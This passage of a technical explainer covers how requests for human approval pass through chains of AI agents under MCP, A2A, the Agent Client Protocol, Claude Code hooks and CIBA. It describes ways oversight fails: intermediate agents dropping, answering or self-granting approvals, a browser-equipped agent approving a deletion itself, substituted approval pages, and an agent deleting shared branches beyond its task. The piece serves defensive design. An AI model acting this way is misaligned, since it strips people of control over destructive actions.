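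Servers will therefore have to handle both for some time. The Ruby library does this with a translation layer that is on by default. When a tool returns an `input_required` result to an older client, the library sends each question as an old-style request, collects the answers and runs the tool's code again, for up to eight rounds. In the TypeScript library, tools written in the old style fail on new connections because the function that paused for an answer now raises an error. If a shop updates its database server and orchestrator but keeps an older maintenance server in the middle of the chain, Dana's form might still not arrive.

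## Passing requests from agent to agent: paused tasks in A2A and questions in the Agent Client Protocol

An MCP server can have an agent behind it, but the protocol treats that agent as a tool. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents give each other work even if different companies run them. The Agent Client Protocol connects a coding agent to the editor a person is working in. Both follow the same principle as MCP, that each program should relay a request to its own client.

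Suppose the shop's maintenance agent belongs to a contractor and calls a hosting company's database agent. A2A assumes such agents don't share their memory, tools or internal state, so no framework can save all three runs together the way LangGraph saves nested graphs. Each company has to save its own agent's run, and the others learn about a pause only from a short status.

### Tasks and their states

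An A2A client starts by sending a message. The remote agent can reply with a message or open a task, a tracked piece of work with an identifier and a status. A context ID groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.

An A2A task starts as submitted and then becomes working. It ends when it becomes completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and *Life of a Task* explains that an ended task can't restart. A task can also pause as input-required, when the agent needs more input from the user, or as auth-required, when the agent needs an authorization it doesn't have.

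A2A 1.0.0 appeared in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents. Version 1.0 renamed the task states, changing `input-required` to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, warns that changes like this affect every parser written for the old format. A program in the middle of a chain that still looked for the old name would miss the pause. To prevent this, clients declare their version with each request, and an agent that doesn't support it must return an error.

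By default, the call that starts a task returns only when the task has ended or paused, so the maintenance agent's software receives a pause as the result of its call. A client that asks for an immediate return has to check the task at intervals, open a stream of updates, or register a web address for notifications. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once but may stop after repeated failures, so a client that relies on notifications alone could miss a question.

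### Asking for information: input-required

Suppose the database agent needs to know whether `orders_2019` includes refunds. It pauses its task and returns this to the maintenance agent:

```jsonc
{
  "task": {
    "id": "db-task-7",
    "contextId": "cleanup-3",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        // sender and message ID omitted
        "parts": [{ "text": "Does orders_2019 include refunds?" }]
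      }
    }
  }
}
```

The maintenance agent's software sends the answer in a new message with the same task ID and context ID, and the database agent continues `db-task-7`. The hosting company keeps the task's state, so the client sends only the answer and the two IDs, whereas in MCP the client has to repeat the original call and return the server's saved state.

The task ID determines where the answer goes. A message with only the context ID can start a new task in the same conversation, leaving the original one waiting. The answer can also come too late. A2A's rules for input-required set no time limit, so the hosting company might mark the task as failed after an hour. If Dana answered after her four-hour meeting, the database agent would return an error, and the maintenance agent would have to open a new task.

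If the connection breaks while the maintenance agent is sending the answer, the agent can send the same message again. A2A allows the receiving agent to detect duplicates by message ID, but doesn't require it to.

Each message also has a role, which is `ROLE_USER` for messages from the client, even if the client is another agent. If the maintenance agent's model guesses that the table contains no refunds, the database agent receives that guess labeled "user".

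### Asking for permission: auth-required

The name of the auth-required state is misleading, because the state covers more than missing logins. Section 7.6 of the A2A specification also uses it for a person's approval before a destructive action, which is what the database agent needs from Dana. A2A's list of states, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reproduces, describes auth-required as meaning that "authentication is required to proceed". That suggests a missing login, and some products use the state that way. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting company systems, has a policy that returns auth-required when a request arrives without a second access token.

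Under section 7.6.1, an agent that asks for authorization must use a task and move it to auth-required. It must also explain in the status what authorization it needs, unless the two sides have arranged the details another way. Under section 7.6.2, the client may send a message to negotiate, correct or reject the request. It may also contact another human, agent or service, or fulfil the request itself.

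The same section makes a chain possible. A client that is itself working on a task for somebody else "may further delegate the authorization request to its client" by moving its own task to auth-required. In Dana's chain, that would work as follows:

1. The database agent moves its task to auth-required, with the message "Deleting 41,200 rows of orders_2019 requires approval."
2. The maintenance agent moves the task it is doing for the orchestrator to auth-required as well, with its own explanation.
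3. The orchestrator's application receives the paused task and shows Dana the request.
4. Dana approves, and the approval goes straight to the database agent.
5. The database agent deletes the rows and completes its task.
6. The maintenance agent finds that the task is complete and finishes its own.

Dana's application can't skip the maintenance agent in step 3 by looking up the database agent's task. A2A agents must show each client only the tasks it has permission to see, and the application is a client of the contractor, not of the hosting company.

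A2A uses the term "credential" for whatever represents the approval in step 4. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the agent must arrange to receive the credential out of band, meaning by some route other than A2A messages, so it doesn't travel back through the chain. An earlier version of A2A had the client obtain new credentials and provide them in its next message, which in a chain would expose them to every agent along the way. If parties still want to pass credentials in A2A messages, the current version recommends making each one usable only by the agent that asked for it.

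This protects the credential but can leave agents in the middle of the chain with an outdated task status. The database agent may continue as soon as the credential arrives, without waiting for a message from the maintenance agent. A2A therefore recommends that the maintenance agent keep a stream open, register for notifications or check the task at intervals. If it did none of these, the database agent could delete the rows while the orchestrator still showed the task as waiting for Dana.

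AGNTCY gives a similar example. An on-call engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow. When a specialist agent wants to restart the payments service, both tasks pause, and the engineer sees that one action alongside the goal. Parts of this design are not yet built. AGNTCY has an approval rule that sends a notification to a person's device, but it hasn't yet connected the rule to auth-required. A2A leaves implementers to define what an approval covers.

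### What obliges the agent in the middle

AGNTCY describes the request as moving along the chain until it reaches something, "ultimately someone", that can decide. A2A does not guarantee this. Its specification uses "may" when describing chaining, and the client is otherwise only expected to act in some way to resolve the request. The contractor's agent could ask another agent for the approval, or grant it on its own authority, and still follow the specification.

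Leaving the client this choice makes sense when, for example, the database agent needs an access token that the contractor already holds. The maintenance agent should supply it, since Dana may not know what the token is for. But the same state also covers the deletion, where the purpose is to ask a person. The status has no standard field that separates these cases, so the maintenance agent has to work out from the explanation which one applies.

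Section 3.4.3 describes how a client continues a task paused in the input-required state but doesn't mention relaying the question. The maintenance agent can still relay it by moving its own task to input-required. Its developers have to decide whether to do this, and it is simpler to write a program that lets the model answer whatever it can.

A hosting company that wants more certainty could use A2A's extensions, which add rules to the protocol. An agent can mark an extension as required in its Agent Card, the public description that clients read before they call it. The agent must then return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for the extension. The hosting company could write an extension that requires clients to forward every deletion request to a person, word for word. The database agent still couldn't check whether the contractor had done so, but the contractor's developers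 would have to accept the rule before any work began. A business contract could then hold the contractor to it.

If nobody forwards the request, the task stays paused and the rows remain, as long as the database agent waits for the credential. A2A presents this mechanism as a fallback for agents that can't get authorization another way, such as by messaging a person directly.

### AG2: a hook for the paused task

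The guide AG2's *Advanced* shows how one framework handles these states in its beta support for A2A. When code on the server side calls `requires_input(...)`, AG2 moves the task to input-required. On the client side, AG2 then runs a function that the developer has registered as `hitl_hook`, and continues the same turn with whatever the function returns:

```python
database_agent = Agent(
    "database",
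    config=A2AConfig(
        card_url="https://db.example.com",
        input_required_timeout=None,  # the default
    ),
    hitl_hook=ask_person,
)
```

`input_required_timeout` limits how long the client waits for the hook. With the default, `None`, it waits indefinitely. That gives a person in a long meeting time to answer, but the guide doesn't mention saving the client's run while it waits. If the contractor restarted its server before Dana answered, it would probably lose the maintenance agent's run. The database agent's task might still be waiting under the same ID, so the contractor could answer it later if it had stored that ID.

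In AG2's example, the hook is Python's `input()`, the same keyboard prompt that early frameworks used. In Dana's chain, the hook runs on the contractor's computer, so the refund question would appear in a terminal that Dana never sees. For the question to reach her, the maintenance agent's own task must also become input-required. AG2's guide doesn't show how to connect the hook to that second pause. Developers could probably do it with a custom executor, a class that lets them control a task from start to finish.

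For auth-required, AG2's client instead raises an error, `A2ATaskAuthRequiredError`. This error is in the same group as those for failed and rejected tasks, even though A2A treats auth-required as a pause. An application that handled the whole group the same way, as the guide suggests for terminal failures, might tell Dana that the cleanup had failed while the request was still open.

The guide's advice for this error is to apply the credentials and retry. But the original task may continue by itself once the credential arrives, so if the retry opens a new task, the database agent could do the same job twice, as after a lost connection in MCP. The error includes the paused task, so a developer can read its ID and follow that task instead of retrying.

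### From the agent to the editor

A2A can bring a request up to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator still needs a way to show it to the person. The Agent Client Protocol standardizes that last step for coding agents. It is unrelated to the Agent Communication Protocol, which has the same initials. The client is typically a code editor, according to *agent-client-protocol 0.4.4*, the documentation of a code library for the protocol.

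Before a risky operation, the agent can send the editor a `session/request_permission` message with the session's ID, details of the tool call and a list of options. An option can allow or reject the operation, either just once or with the choice remembered. The editor returns the ID of the option the user selected.

The editor doesn't always ask the user, because the Agent Client Protocol lets clients allow or reject requests automatically according to the user's settings. Rivet's *Approvals* describes agentOS, a system for running agents that approves every permission request without a person unless the developer changes the default policy, `allow_all`. With the policy `ask`, agentOS instead records the request so that an application can present the choices to someone.

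Permission requests in the first version of the protocol describe a tool call. benbrandt's *v2 Permission Requests* proposes that version 2 give every prompt a title and make the tool call optional, so that an agent can ask permission for other things, such as a plan. Version 2 also requires the agent to treat an open request as not approved if the user cancels the work, according to the Agent Client Protocol.

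Open questions use a separate message, `elicitation/create`, which Agent Client Protocol (2026) declared stable on July 24. It adapts MCP's forms and web links and keeps the same three answers, accept, decline and cancel. But the agent sends the question directly over the open connection, as MCP servers did before their redesign. This probably works better here than in MCP because an editor and its agent usually keep one connection for the whole session.

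Each question has one of three scopes, which tell the editor where it belongs:

- A session-scoped question has a `sessionId`, so the editor can show it in the right conversation.
- A question scoped to a tool call also has a `toolCallId`, so the editor can show it beside the action that caused it.
- A request-scoped question belongs to no session. It has the ID of a request from the editor that the agent hasn't answered yet, for example while the user is signing in.

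The protocol also deals with some of the relay problems that MCP leaves open. In version 2, an editor that can't display a form should return an error, because `decline` and `cancel` are supposed to report a person's choice. An agent that forwards questions from an MCP server must also translate the editor's declaration of elicitation support before passing it to the server. In MCP, an empty declaration means that the client can show forms, but in the Agent Client Protocol it means that the client can show nothing. If the agent copied the declaration unchanged, the server might send a form that nobody could see.

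### Which session a subagent belongs to

Suppose Luis, a developer at the shop, runs the cleanup from his editor, which has opened one session with the orchestrator. If the database agent works inside that session, its request can use the same `sessionId`, and a `toolCallId` can link the request to the orchestrator's call to the maintenance agent. The editor can then show Luis the question next to the work that led to it.

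Some coding agents, however, give each subagent its own session. The editor didn't open that session and may not recognize its ID, which would leave it nowhere to show the prompt. Contributors to the coding agent OpenCode have written fixes for this kind of fault. The protocol has no standard way to describe subagents, according to a contributor's draft in the discussion *Add new ToolKind*. The draft would make each subagent a child session with a link to its parent.

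*Subagent Tool Dispatch*, a design document for GitHub's Copilot SDK, describes a solution to the same problem outside the Agent Client Protocol. The SDK registers only the sessions that the application creates, but the Copilot command-line program starts a new session for each subagent. The program therefore announces each subagent before its first request, and the SDK stores the subagent's name and the new session's parent. When a permission request or question arrives, the SDK looks up the parent and passes the request to the parent's handler. For a chain like Luis's, with two layers of subagents, the SDK would have to repeat the lookup until it reached the session that the application created.

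The Agent Client Protocol requires the editor to identify the agent that is asking, but as with MCP, the editor can identify only the program it is connected to. Luis would see the orchestrator's name unless the orchestrator's software added the database agent's name.

A remote database agent has no session in the editor. When its A2A task becomes auth-required, the orchestrator's software has to turn the pause into a `session/request_permission` message. If Luis rejects the request, the software should send the rejection to the paused task, since the database agent has no other way to receive it. If he allows it, the editor returns only the ID of the option he selected, but the database agent needs a credential. The orchestrator's developers still have to build the step that turns his approval into a credential the database agent will accept.

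## Reaching the person by a separate channel

Under the fourth view, an important request should bypass the other programs in the chain, because any of them could shorten it, answer it or lose it. The software that needs the approval contacts the person directly, through a phone notification or a web page, and gets the answer back the same way or through a service it trusts. Some current tools use a separate channel only for the question, while others use one for the answer too.

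### Hooks that send a message

Suppose Dana is away from her desk when Claude Code needs her permission for the deletion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* suggests using a `PermissionRequest` hook to send her a Slack message, an email or a push notification. The hook is a program that Claude Code runs when it is about to ask, and it receives the tool's name and arguments. Developers can also use a `Notification` hook, which runs only after the prompt has waited about six seconds, so Dana wouldn't get messages for prompts she answers right away.

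A `PermissionRequest` hook can also return a decision, so the shop could add two buttons to the Slack message and pass Dana's click back to Claude Code. If the application also shows its own prompt, the first decision applies. Returning a decision from the hook helps most in unattended runs. According to Anthropic, when a background subagent can't show a prompt, Claude Code still runs the hooks and denies the call only if none of them returns a decision.

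However, Claude Code can't verify that Dana clicked the button, because the hook sends it only the decision. Anthropic accounts for this in one case, when a tool server marks a tool as requiring user interaction. A hook's "allow" then can't skip the approval prompt.

A `PreToolUse` hook, which runs before a tool call, can also time out while waiting for Dana's click. Claude Code then normally discards the hook's output and applies the ordinary permission rules. If a standing approval already covered the delete function, the rows would be deleted before Dana read the message on her phone. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a hook that fails or times out stops the call.

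### Letting the process exit while the person decides

A `PreToolUse` hook can also return `defer`, which ends the turn without running the tool. If the shop ran a single agent from its own program, a deferred deletion would go as follows:

1. Claude calls the delete function, and the hook returns `defer`.
2. Claude Code stops and gives the shop's program the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. The session stays on disk.
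3. The program sends Dana the request by whatever route the shop prefers, and no Claude Code process has to run in the meantime.
4. When she answers, the program resumes the session. The same call triggers the hook again, and the hook now returns `allow` or `deny`.

Anthropic sets no time limit on the wait, but Claude Code deletes old sessions after 30 days by default. If Dana hasn't answered when the program resumes the session, the hook can defer the call again. The program should not send a new prompt at that point, because Claude would answer it without the tool's result and never run the call.

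`defer` works only in non-interactive mode, and only if Claude makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model made two delete calls in one turn, Claude Code would ignore the deferral and apply the normal permission rules to both. Anthropic's instructions for `defer` don't mention subagents, so the shop would have to test whether the database agent's call, two levels down, can be deferred.

Neither mechanism determines who should decide. Companies often handle that with an approval queue, where each request has a named approver. Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a commercial service of this kind, with examples that include an AI agent about to change a production system. The calling program specifies the approver and writes the request, Truora shows it on the approver's device, and the decision goes to a web address the program has registered. Truora adds a checksum,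 a short value computed from data and used to detect later changes to it.

### MCP's URL mode

The Model Context Protocol offers a separate channel through the browser. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed it in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* for passwords and other credentials, access to outside services, and payments. They argued that without it, servers resorted to insecure practices such as asking for secret keys in ordinary forms. A person can also use a browser page to confirm a deletion.

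If the database agent were a tool behind an MCP server, the server could end the maintenance agent's call with this result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "approve_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "url",
        "url": "https://db.example.com/approvals/8c1f",
        "message": "Review the deletion of orders_2019 on this page."
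      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "db-state"
}
```

With a single client between Dana and the server, the exchange has six steps:

1. The client calls the tool and declares that it supports URL mode.
2. The server records the pending request and returns the result above.
3. The client shows Dana the message and the full address, and asks whether to open the page. It must not load the page in advance.
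4. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser window that neither the client nor the model can inspect. It then repeats the call with the action `accept` and the server's `requestState`.
5. Dana signs in on the page, reads the details, and chooses to delete or keep the table. Her browser sends the choice directly to the server.
6. The server acts on her choice and returns the result to the client.

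The client receives the page's address but not what Dana reads or types there. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, sensitive data entered this way also stays out of the model's context and away from any servers in between.

In Dana's chain, however, the address still has to travel up through the maintenance server, which could drop it so that she never sees the page. The maintenance server could also substitute a page of its own. The database server would then receive no approval and would not delete the rows, but Dana might have typed her password into the substituted page. Clients must show her the domain, but this helps only if she knows which domain to expect.

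MCP also forbids servers to send a link that opens a page already signed in as the user, because a malicious client could use it to impersonate them. With such a link, a maintenance agent with a browser tool could open the page and approve the deletion itself. The server must check that the person who opens the page is the person it asked.

### Why "accept" doesn't mean yes

In form mode, `accept` means that Dana submitted the form, but in URL mode it means only that she agreed to open the page. She may not have read the page yet, or may close it without choosing. If the server treated `accept` as permission, it could delete 41,200 rows before she had seen the number. A client that automatically accepts every elicitation does no harm here as long as the server waits for her choice on the page.

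The server receives Dana's choice through its own page. If she uses another service's page instead, as when she grants access to an outside account, that service sends her browser back to the server. The client doesn't receive her choice in either case, but it has to send the call that leads to the deletion.

In the November 2025 version of MCP, each URL request had an `elicitationId`, and the server could send the client a notice with the same identifier when Dana had finished. The client could then repeat its call automatically. Delivery wasn't guaranteed, so Barbettini and Dawson wrote that clients shouldn't wait for the notice indefinitely.

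The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol removed both the notice and the identifier, because servers no longer start messages. The client now repeats the original call to find out whether Dana has finished. The server checks using `requestState` or its own records, and asks again if she hasn't. It may instead hold the repeated call open until she decides, but doing so through a four-hour meeting would bring back the long-lived connections that the redesign was meant to remove. The specification recommends that clients give users buttons to retry or cancel.

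So even after Dana clicks "delete", the database server may do nothing until the maintenance server repeats its call, and the maintenance server may be waiting for the orchestrator's client to repeat its own call. The database server could instead delete the rows as soon as she clicks and keep the result for the next call, but then an agent that had stopped waiting might report that the table was still there.

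Removing the identifier also gave server developers more work. A server that sends a user to another company's sign-in page needs a secret value that comes back with the user, so it can match the returning browser to the right request. According to *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, a post by the identity software company Descope, documentation for the C# and Go libraries showed developers using `elicitationId` for this. Servers must now create the value themselves, store it with the verified user, and check it when the user returns.

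### Asking through an identity provider

Unlike URL mode, client-initiated backchannel authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, doesn't need a client that can show Dana a link. An application asks an identity provider, the service an organization uses to sign people in, to get a person's approval. The provider contacts that person on their own device. If the person agrees, the application receives an access token, a string that other services accept as permission.

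*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) was written with call centers, bank branches and shop payment terminals in mind. There, the device that needs the approval may belong to a bank or a shop, while the person approves on a phone. An agent three levels down a chain is in a similar position because it has no screen that Dana can see.

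To start a request, the database agent's software must hold three things:

- **An address**, namely the identity provider's endpoint for these requests.
- **A credential of its own.** The shop has to register the software with the identity provider, which rejects callers it can't authenticate. The credential belongs in the tool's code, where the model can't read it.
- **The right person's identity**, which CIBA calls a hint. The hint can be an email address or another identifier, a signed token that names the person, or an ID token from an earlier sign-in.

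The database agent is least likely to have the person's identity. Its task is "Remove the old table orders_2019", which doesn't mention Dana. If the model took an email address from the task, a mistake or an injected instruction earlier in the chain could send the request to the wrong person. An ID token from Dana's sign-in to the chat application wouldn't normally help either, because the identity provider should check that it issued the token to the program presenting it. The orchestrator's application could pass down a signed hint identifying Dana, which the agents in between might lose but couldn't edit.

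More simply, the shop could store the approver in the tool's settings. The delete tool could look up who is responsible for each table and send requests about order records to the head of finance, who isn't part of the conversation.

### Dana's deletion, step by step

Suppose the tool's settings name Dana. The delete tool counts the rows and sends this request, shown here without the credential and with line breaks added:

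```http
POST /bc-authorize

scope=openid tables.delete
&login_hint=dana@shop.example
&binding_message=K7QP:DELETE:orders_2019:41200-rows
&requested_expiry=300
```

`scope` lists the permissions requested, and `tables.delete` is the shop's own name for one of them. `binding_message` is a short text that should appear both on Dana's phone and where the request began, so that she can match the two. Fernandez and colleagues recommend including a random value, here `K7QP`. The identity provider answers immediately:

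```json
{
  "auth_req_id": "1c266114-a1be-4252-8ad1-04986c5b9ac1",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "interval": 5
}
```

While the provider notifies Dana, the tool asks for the result every five seconds, sending the `auth_req_id` and its credential each time. It can receive five kinds of answer:

- `authorization_pending` means that Dana hasn't decided.
- `slow_down` means the same, but the tool must wait at least five seconds longer between attempts from then on.
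- `access_denied` means that she refused.
- `expired_token` means that time ran out, so the tool has to make a new request.
- An access token means that she approved.

The tool presents the token to the database, which deletes the rows. The database itself should check the token, because otherwise a faulty agent could call the database without asking anyone. Only the program that made the request can collect the token, and only once. If the maintenance agent found the `auth_req_id` in a log, it couldn't use the ID without the database agent's credential.

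CIBA has two alternatives to polling. In ping mode, the provider notifies the application when a result is ready, and in push mode it sends the tokens directly. Both require the application to have a web address that the provider can reach.

The maintenance agent and the orchestrator still wait while the tool polls. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes a push-notification flow that limits each request to 300 seconds. Covering Dana's four-hour meeting would take 48 consecutive requests, each with its own notification. For long waits, the developers should combine CIBA with a saved pause and send the request when she is likely to answer. A paused task in the Agent2Agent protocol suits this because its auth-required state is meant for credentials that arrive by another route.

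Several identity companies now offer CIBA for agents. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes approval by push notification, SMS or email, and its example uses include purchases through a chatbot. In Descope's pattern, the agent retries a tool call with the token the user approved. Truora's service extends CIBA to longer requests. Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* documents the general flow, which agent developers could also use.

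### A notification without the conversation

A phone notification gives Dana much less context than the chat window. Auth0 limits the binding message to 64 characters and doesn't allow question marks. `DELETE:orders_2019:41200-rows` identifies the action but omits the refunds and the cleanup she requested that morning. The random code helps her only if the maintenance agent and the orchestrator pass it up to the chat window. If either drops it, she has nothing to compare with the code on her phone and should probably refuse.

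The message doesn't have to contain everything. Auth0 can attach `authorization_details`, a structured description of the permission requested, and show it on the phone. Truora's requests can hold tables, images, attachments and a form for the answer. A URL-mode page can show whatever the server's developers choose, including a sample of the rows. The database agent's software can supply facts about the table this way, and they may be more accurate than a summary that has passed through two models. But it can't supply the reasons for the deletion, because they are in Dana's conversation with the orchestrator.

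Plain CIBA also has no way to send back an explanation. A refusal is an error code, with no field where Dana could write that the accountants still need the table. The lack of a text field also makes CIBA a poor fit for open questions, although Truora's form or a web page could ask whether the table contains refunds.

### Requests from agents the person doesn't know

Dana never chose the database agent and may not recognize its name on her phone. If she often receives requests from unfamiliar agents, she may start approving them out of habit, or ignore one that matters.

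Only registered programs can start a CIBA request, which offers some protection. But a compromised registered program could still prompt anyone whose email address it knows. CIBA addresses this with an optional user code, a secret that the person gives the application for each request and that the application must not store. This is practical at a bank counter, but in Dana's chain the database agent would have to ask for the code through the agents that the separate channel was meant to avoid. Fernandez and colleagues say identity providers can typically omit the code for applications that already have a secure session with the user, or that don't identify people by a fixed value such as an email address. An application that identifies the person by a signed hint issued for one task would fall into the second group.

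In its rules for sharing identity data, the Australian identity scheme ConnectID (2026) requires every CIBA request to include a readable statement of its purpose. That would help Dana judge a request if the sender's description is accurate.

### What it costs to set up

A hook that posts to Slack may take an afternoon to write, but CIBA takes more setup. Auth0 requires a company to configure the flow for its account and for each application, choose a notification channel, and register the types of detail a request may contain. The approvers need a device that the provider can reach, and the company has to store and replace each application's credential. URL mode avoids most of this, but the server's developers have to build a page that requires sign-in and keep records of pending requests.

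The shop can avoid registering every agent by putting the request in the delete tool. One credential then covers every chain that ends in that tool. The shop will probably also need to reserve the separate channel for actions that are hard to undo, because Auth0 treats every CIBA request as a new authorization and doesn't check earlier approvals, so Dana would get a notification for each deletion.

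## Asking less often: standing approvals, inherited permissions and classifiers

Agents doing routine work can ask for approval dozens of times a day, and a person who gets that many requests tends to stop reading them. Dana could keep up with a notification for every deletion only if her agents deleted tables rarely, say once a month. On the fifth view, rules, isolation and automatic reviewers should handle most calls, so that Dana sees only the few that need her judgement. A company can combine this view with any of the other four, because it only reduces the number of requests.

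### How carefully people read prompts

*Let the Agent Do It* (2026) describes earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings, which found that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

Most published numbers for coding agents come from Anthropic. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

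A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands that they should approve. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

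Anthropic sells the product that the result favors. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a company's database might do better. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, since they were just as low at the start.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which can run any script, so they permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

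Experienced Claude Code users approve more work automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. But Anthropic notes, in the text reprinted by The Greek Courier, that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

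*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt told the user too little. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report sessions that go well.

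*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person for approval can be less safe than sending fewer. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, but by the three-hundredth is likely to approve a malicious action along with the rest. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

### Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested one of the proposed remedies and got less encouraging results. The 113 participants, who don't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action. A second decided on the 10 actions that a language model had picked out, including all of those 7. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four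 kinds of action, including deletion.

The people who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for the people who decided on every action and 54% for the group with the language model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules decided little on their own. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came back as prompts. One was the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, which 17 of 29 people approved after choosing "ask", compared with 12 of 34 among those who decided on every action.

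The group that saw every prompt approved 94% of the actions the task required and stopped most of the others, so it wasn't approving blindly. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas many coding agents show a raw command.

Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes can't tire people the way a full working day can, so the study doesn't refute the evidence on fatigue. Yan also added participants only to the group that set rules late in recruitment, which weakens the comparison. But the result is evidence against the idea that people judge requests better simply because they get fewer of them.

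### Rules, isolation and permission modes

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching tool calls run, an ask rule prompts the user first, and a deny rule blocks the calls. A rule can cover a whole tool or only commands that match a pattern, such as `git push *`. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules apply in every mode.

Isolation limits what an action can reach, so the software doesn't have to ask about it. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that running sandboxed commands without asking cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The protection depends on configuring the sandbox correctly. Dana's shop could give the database agent a login that reaches only test tables and let it delete those without asking. This wouldn't help with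 `orders_2019`, which is real data.

If no rule covers a call, the session's permission mode determines what happens. Suppose `delete_rows` is a tool on the shop's MCP server and no rule mentions it:

| Mode | What happens to the `delete_rows` call |
|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Claude Code asks Dana |
| `acceptEdits` | Claude Code asks Dana, because the mode covers only file edits and common file commands |
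| `plan` | Claude has instructions to propose the deletion without carrying it out |
| `auto` | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the call |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies the call |
| `bypassPermissions` | The call runs |

Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### "Always allow", given for a test table

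Suppose the database agent first proposes deleting `test_orders`, a table of made-up orders. Dana's prompt offers "Always allow", and she clicks it because she doesn't care about test data. If the shop uses the OpenAI Agents SDK, the application records her choice on the pending item in its approval list:

```typescript
state.approve(item, { alwaysApprove: true });
```

According to OpenAI, this approves the same tool for the rest of the run. When the database agent then calls `delete_rows` for `orders_2019`, the call runs without asking Dana. A `needsApproval` function that singles out order tables apparently wouldn't make the run pause, because the stored approval already covers the call. A saved run keeps its approvals, so this one still applies if the run pauses for another reason on Friday and resumes on Monday.

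An allow rule in Claude Code can last much longer, because a rule in a settings file also applies to later sessions. Anthropic warns that a rule added for one plugin's subagent covers the entire session. Three months after Dana's click, a colleague might add a reporting agent that clears out tables it classifies as stale. When it calls `delete_rows`, the rule matches and nobody gets a prompt. Dana's approval now covers an agent that didn't exist when she gave it, doing a task she has never heard of. The database team may also have changed the tool since then, for example to delete linked customer records too.

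The approval would be safer if it covered one table, one agent and a limited time. Yan mentions Conleash, a research system that reuses an approval only within specified limits on the tool and its arguments. The shop could get much of the benefit by offering a separate `delete_test_rows` tool whose login can access only the test rows. Dana could then allow it permanently without risking the orders.

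### A classifier in place of the person

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's deny rules and explicit ask rules before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*. File reads and most edits in the working directory go ahead without the classifier. Shell commands, calls to outside tools and subagent launches go to the classifier unless a rule already covers them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage examines the same material with written-out reasoning, which clears many false alarms. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because persuasive ones could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain instructions aimed at it.

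The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block that, since the user may have meant only local copies. Dana's "clean up old data" is just as vague, and she never named `orders_2019`, so the classifier should block its deletion too.

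Claude then receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to proceed. Dana can clear the block by naming the action and the table, but "you can delete tables" isn't specific enough. Her approval covers only one deletion unless she makes it a standing approval. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting her.

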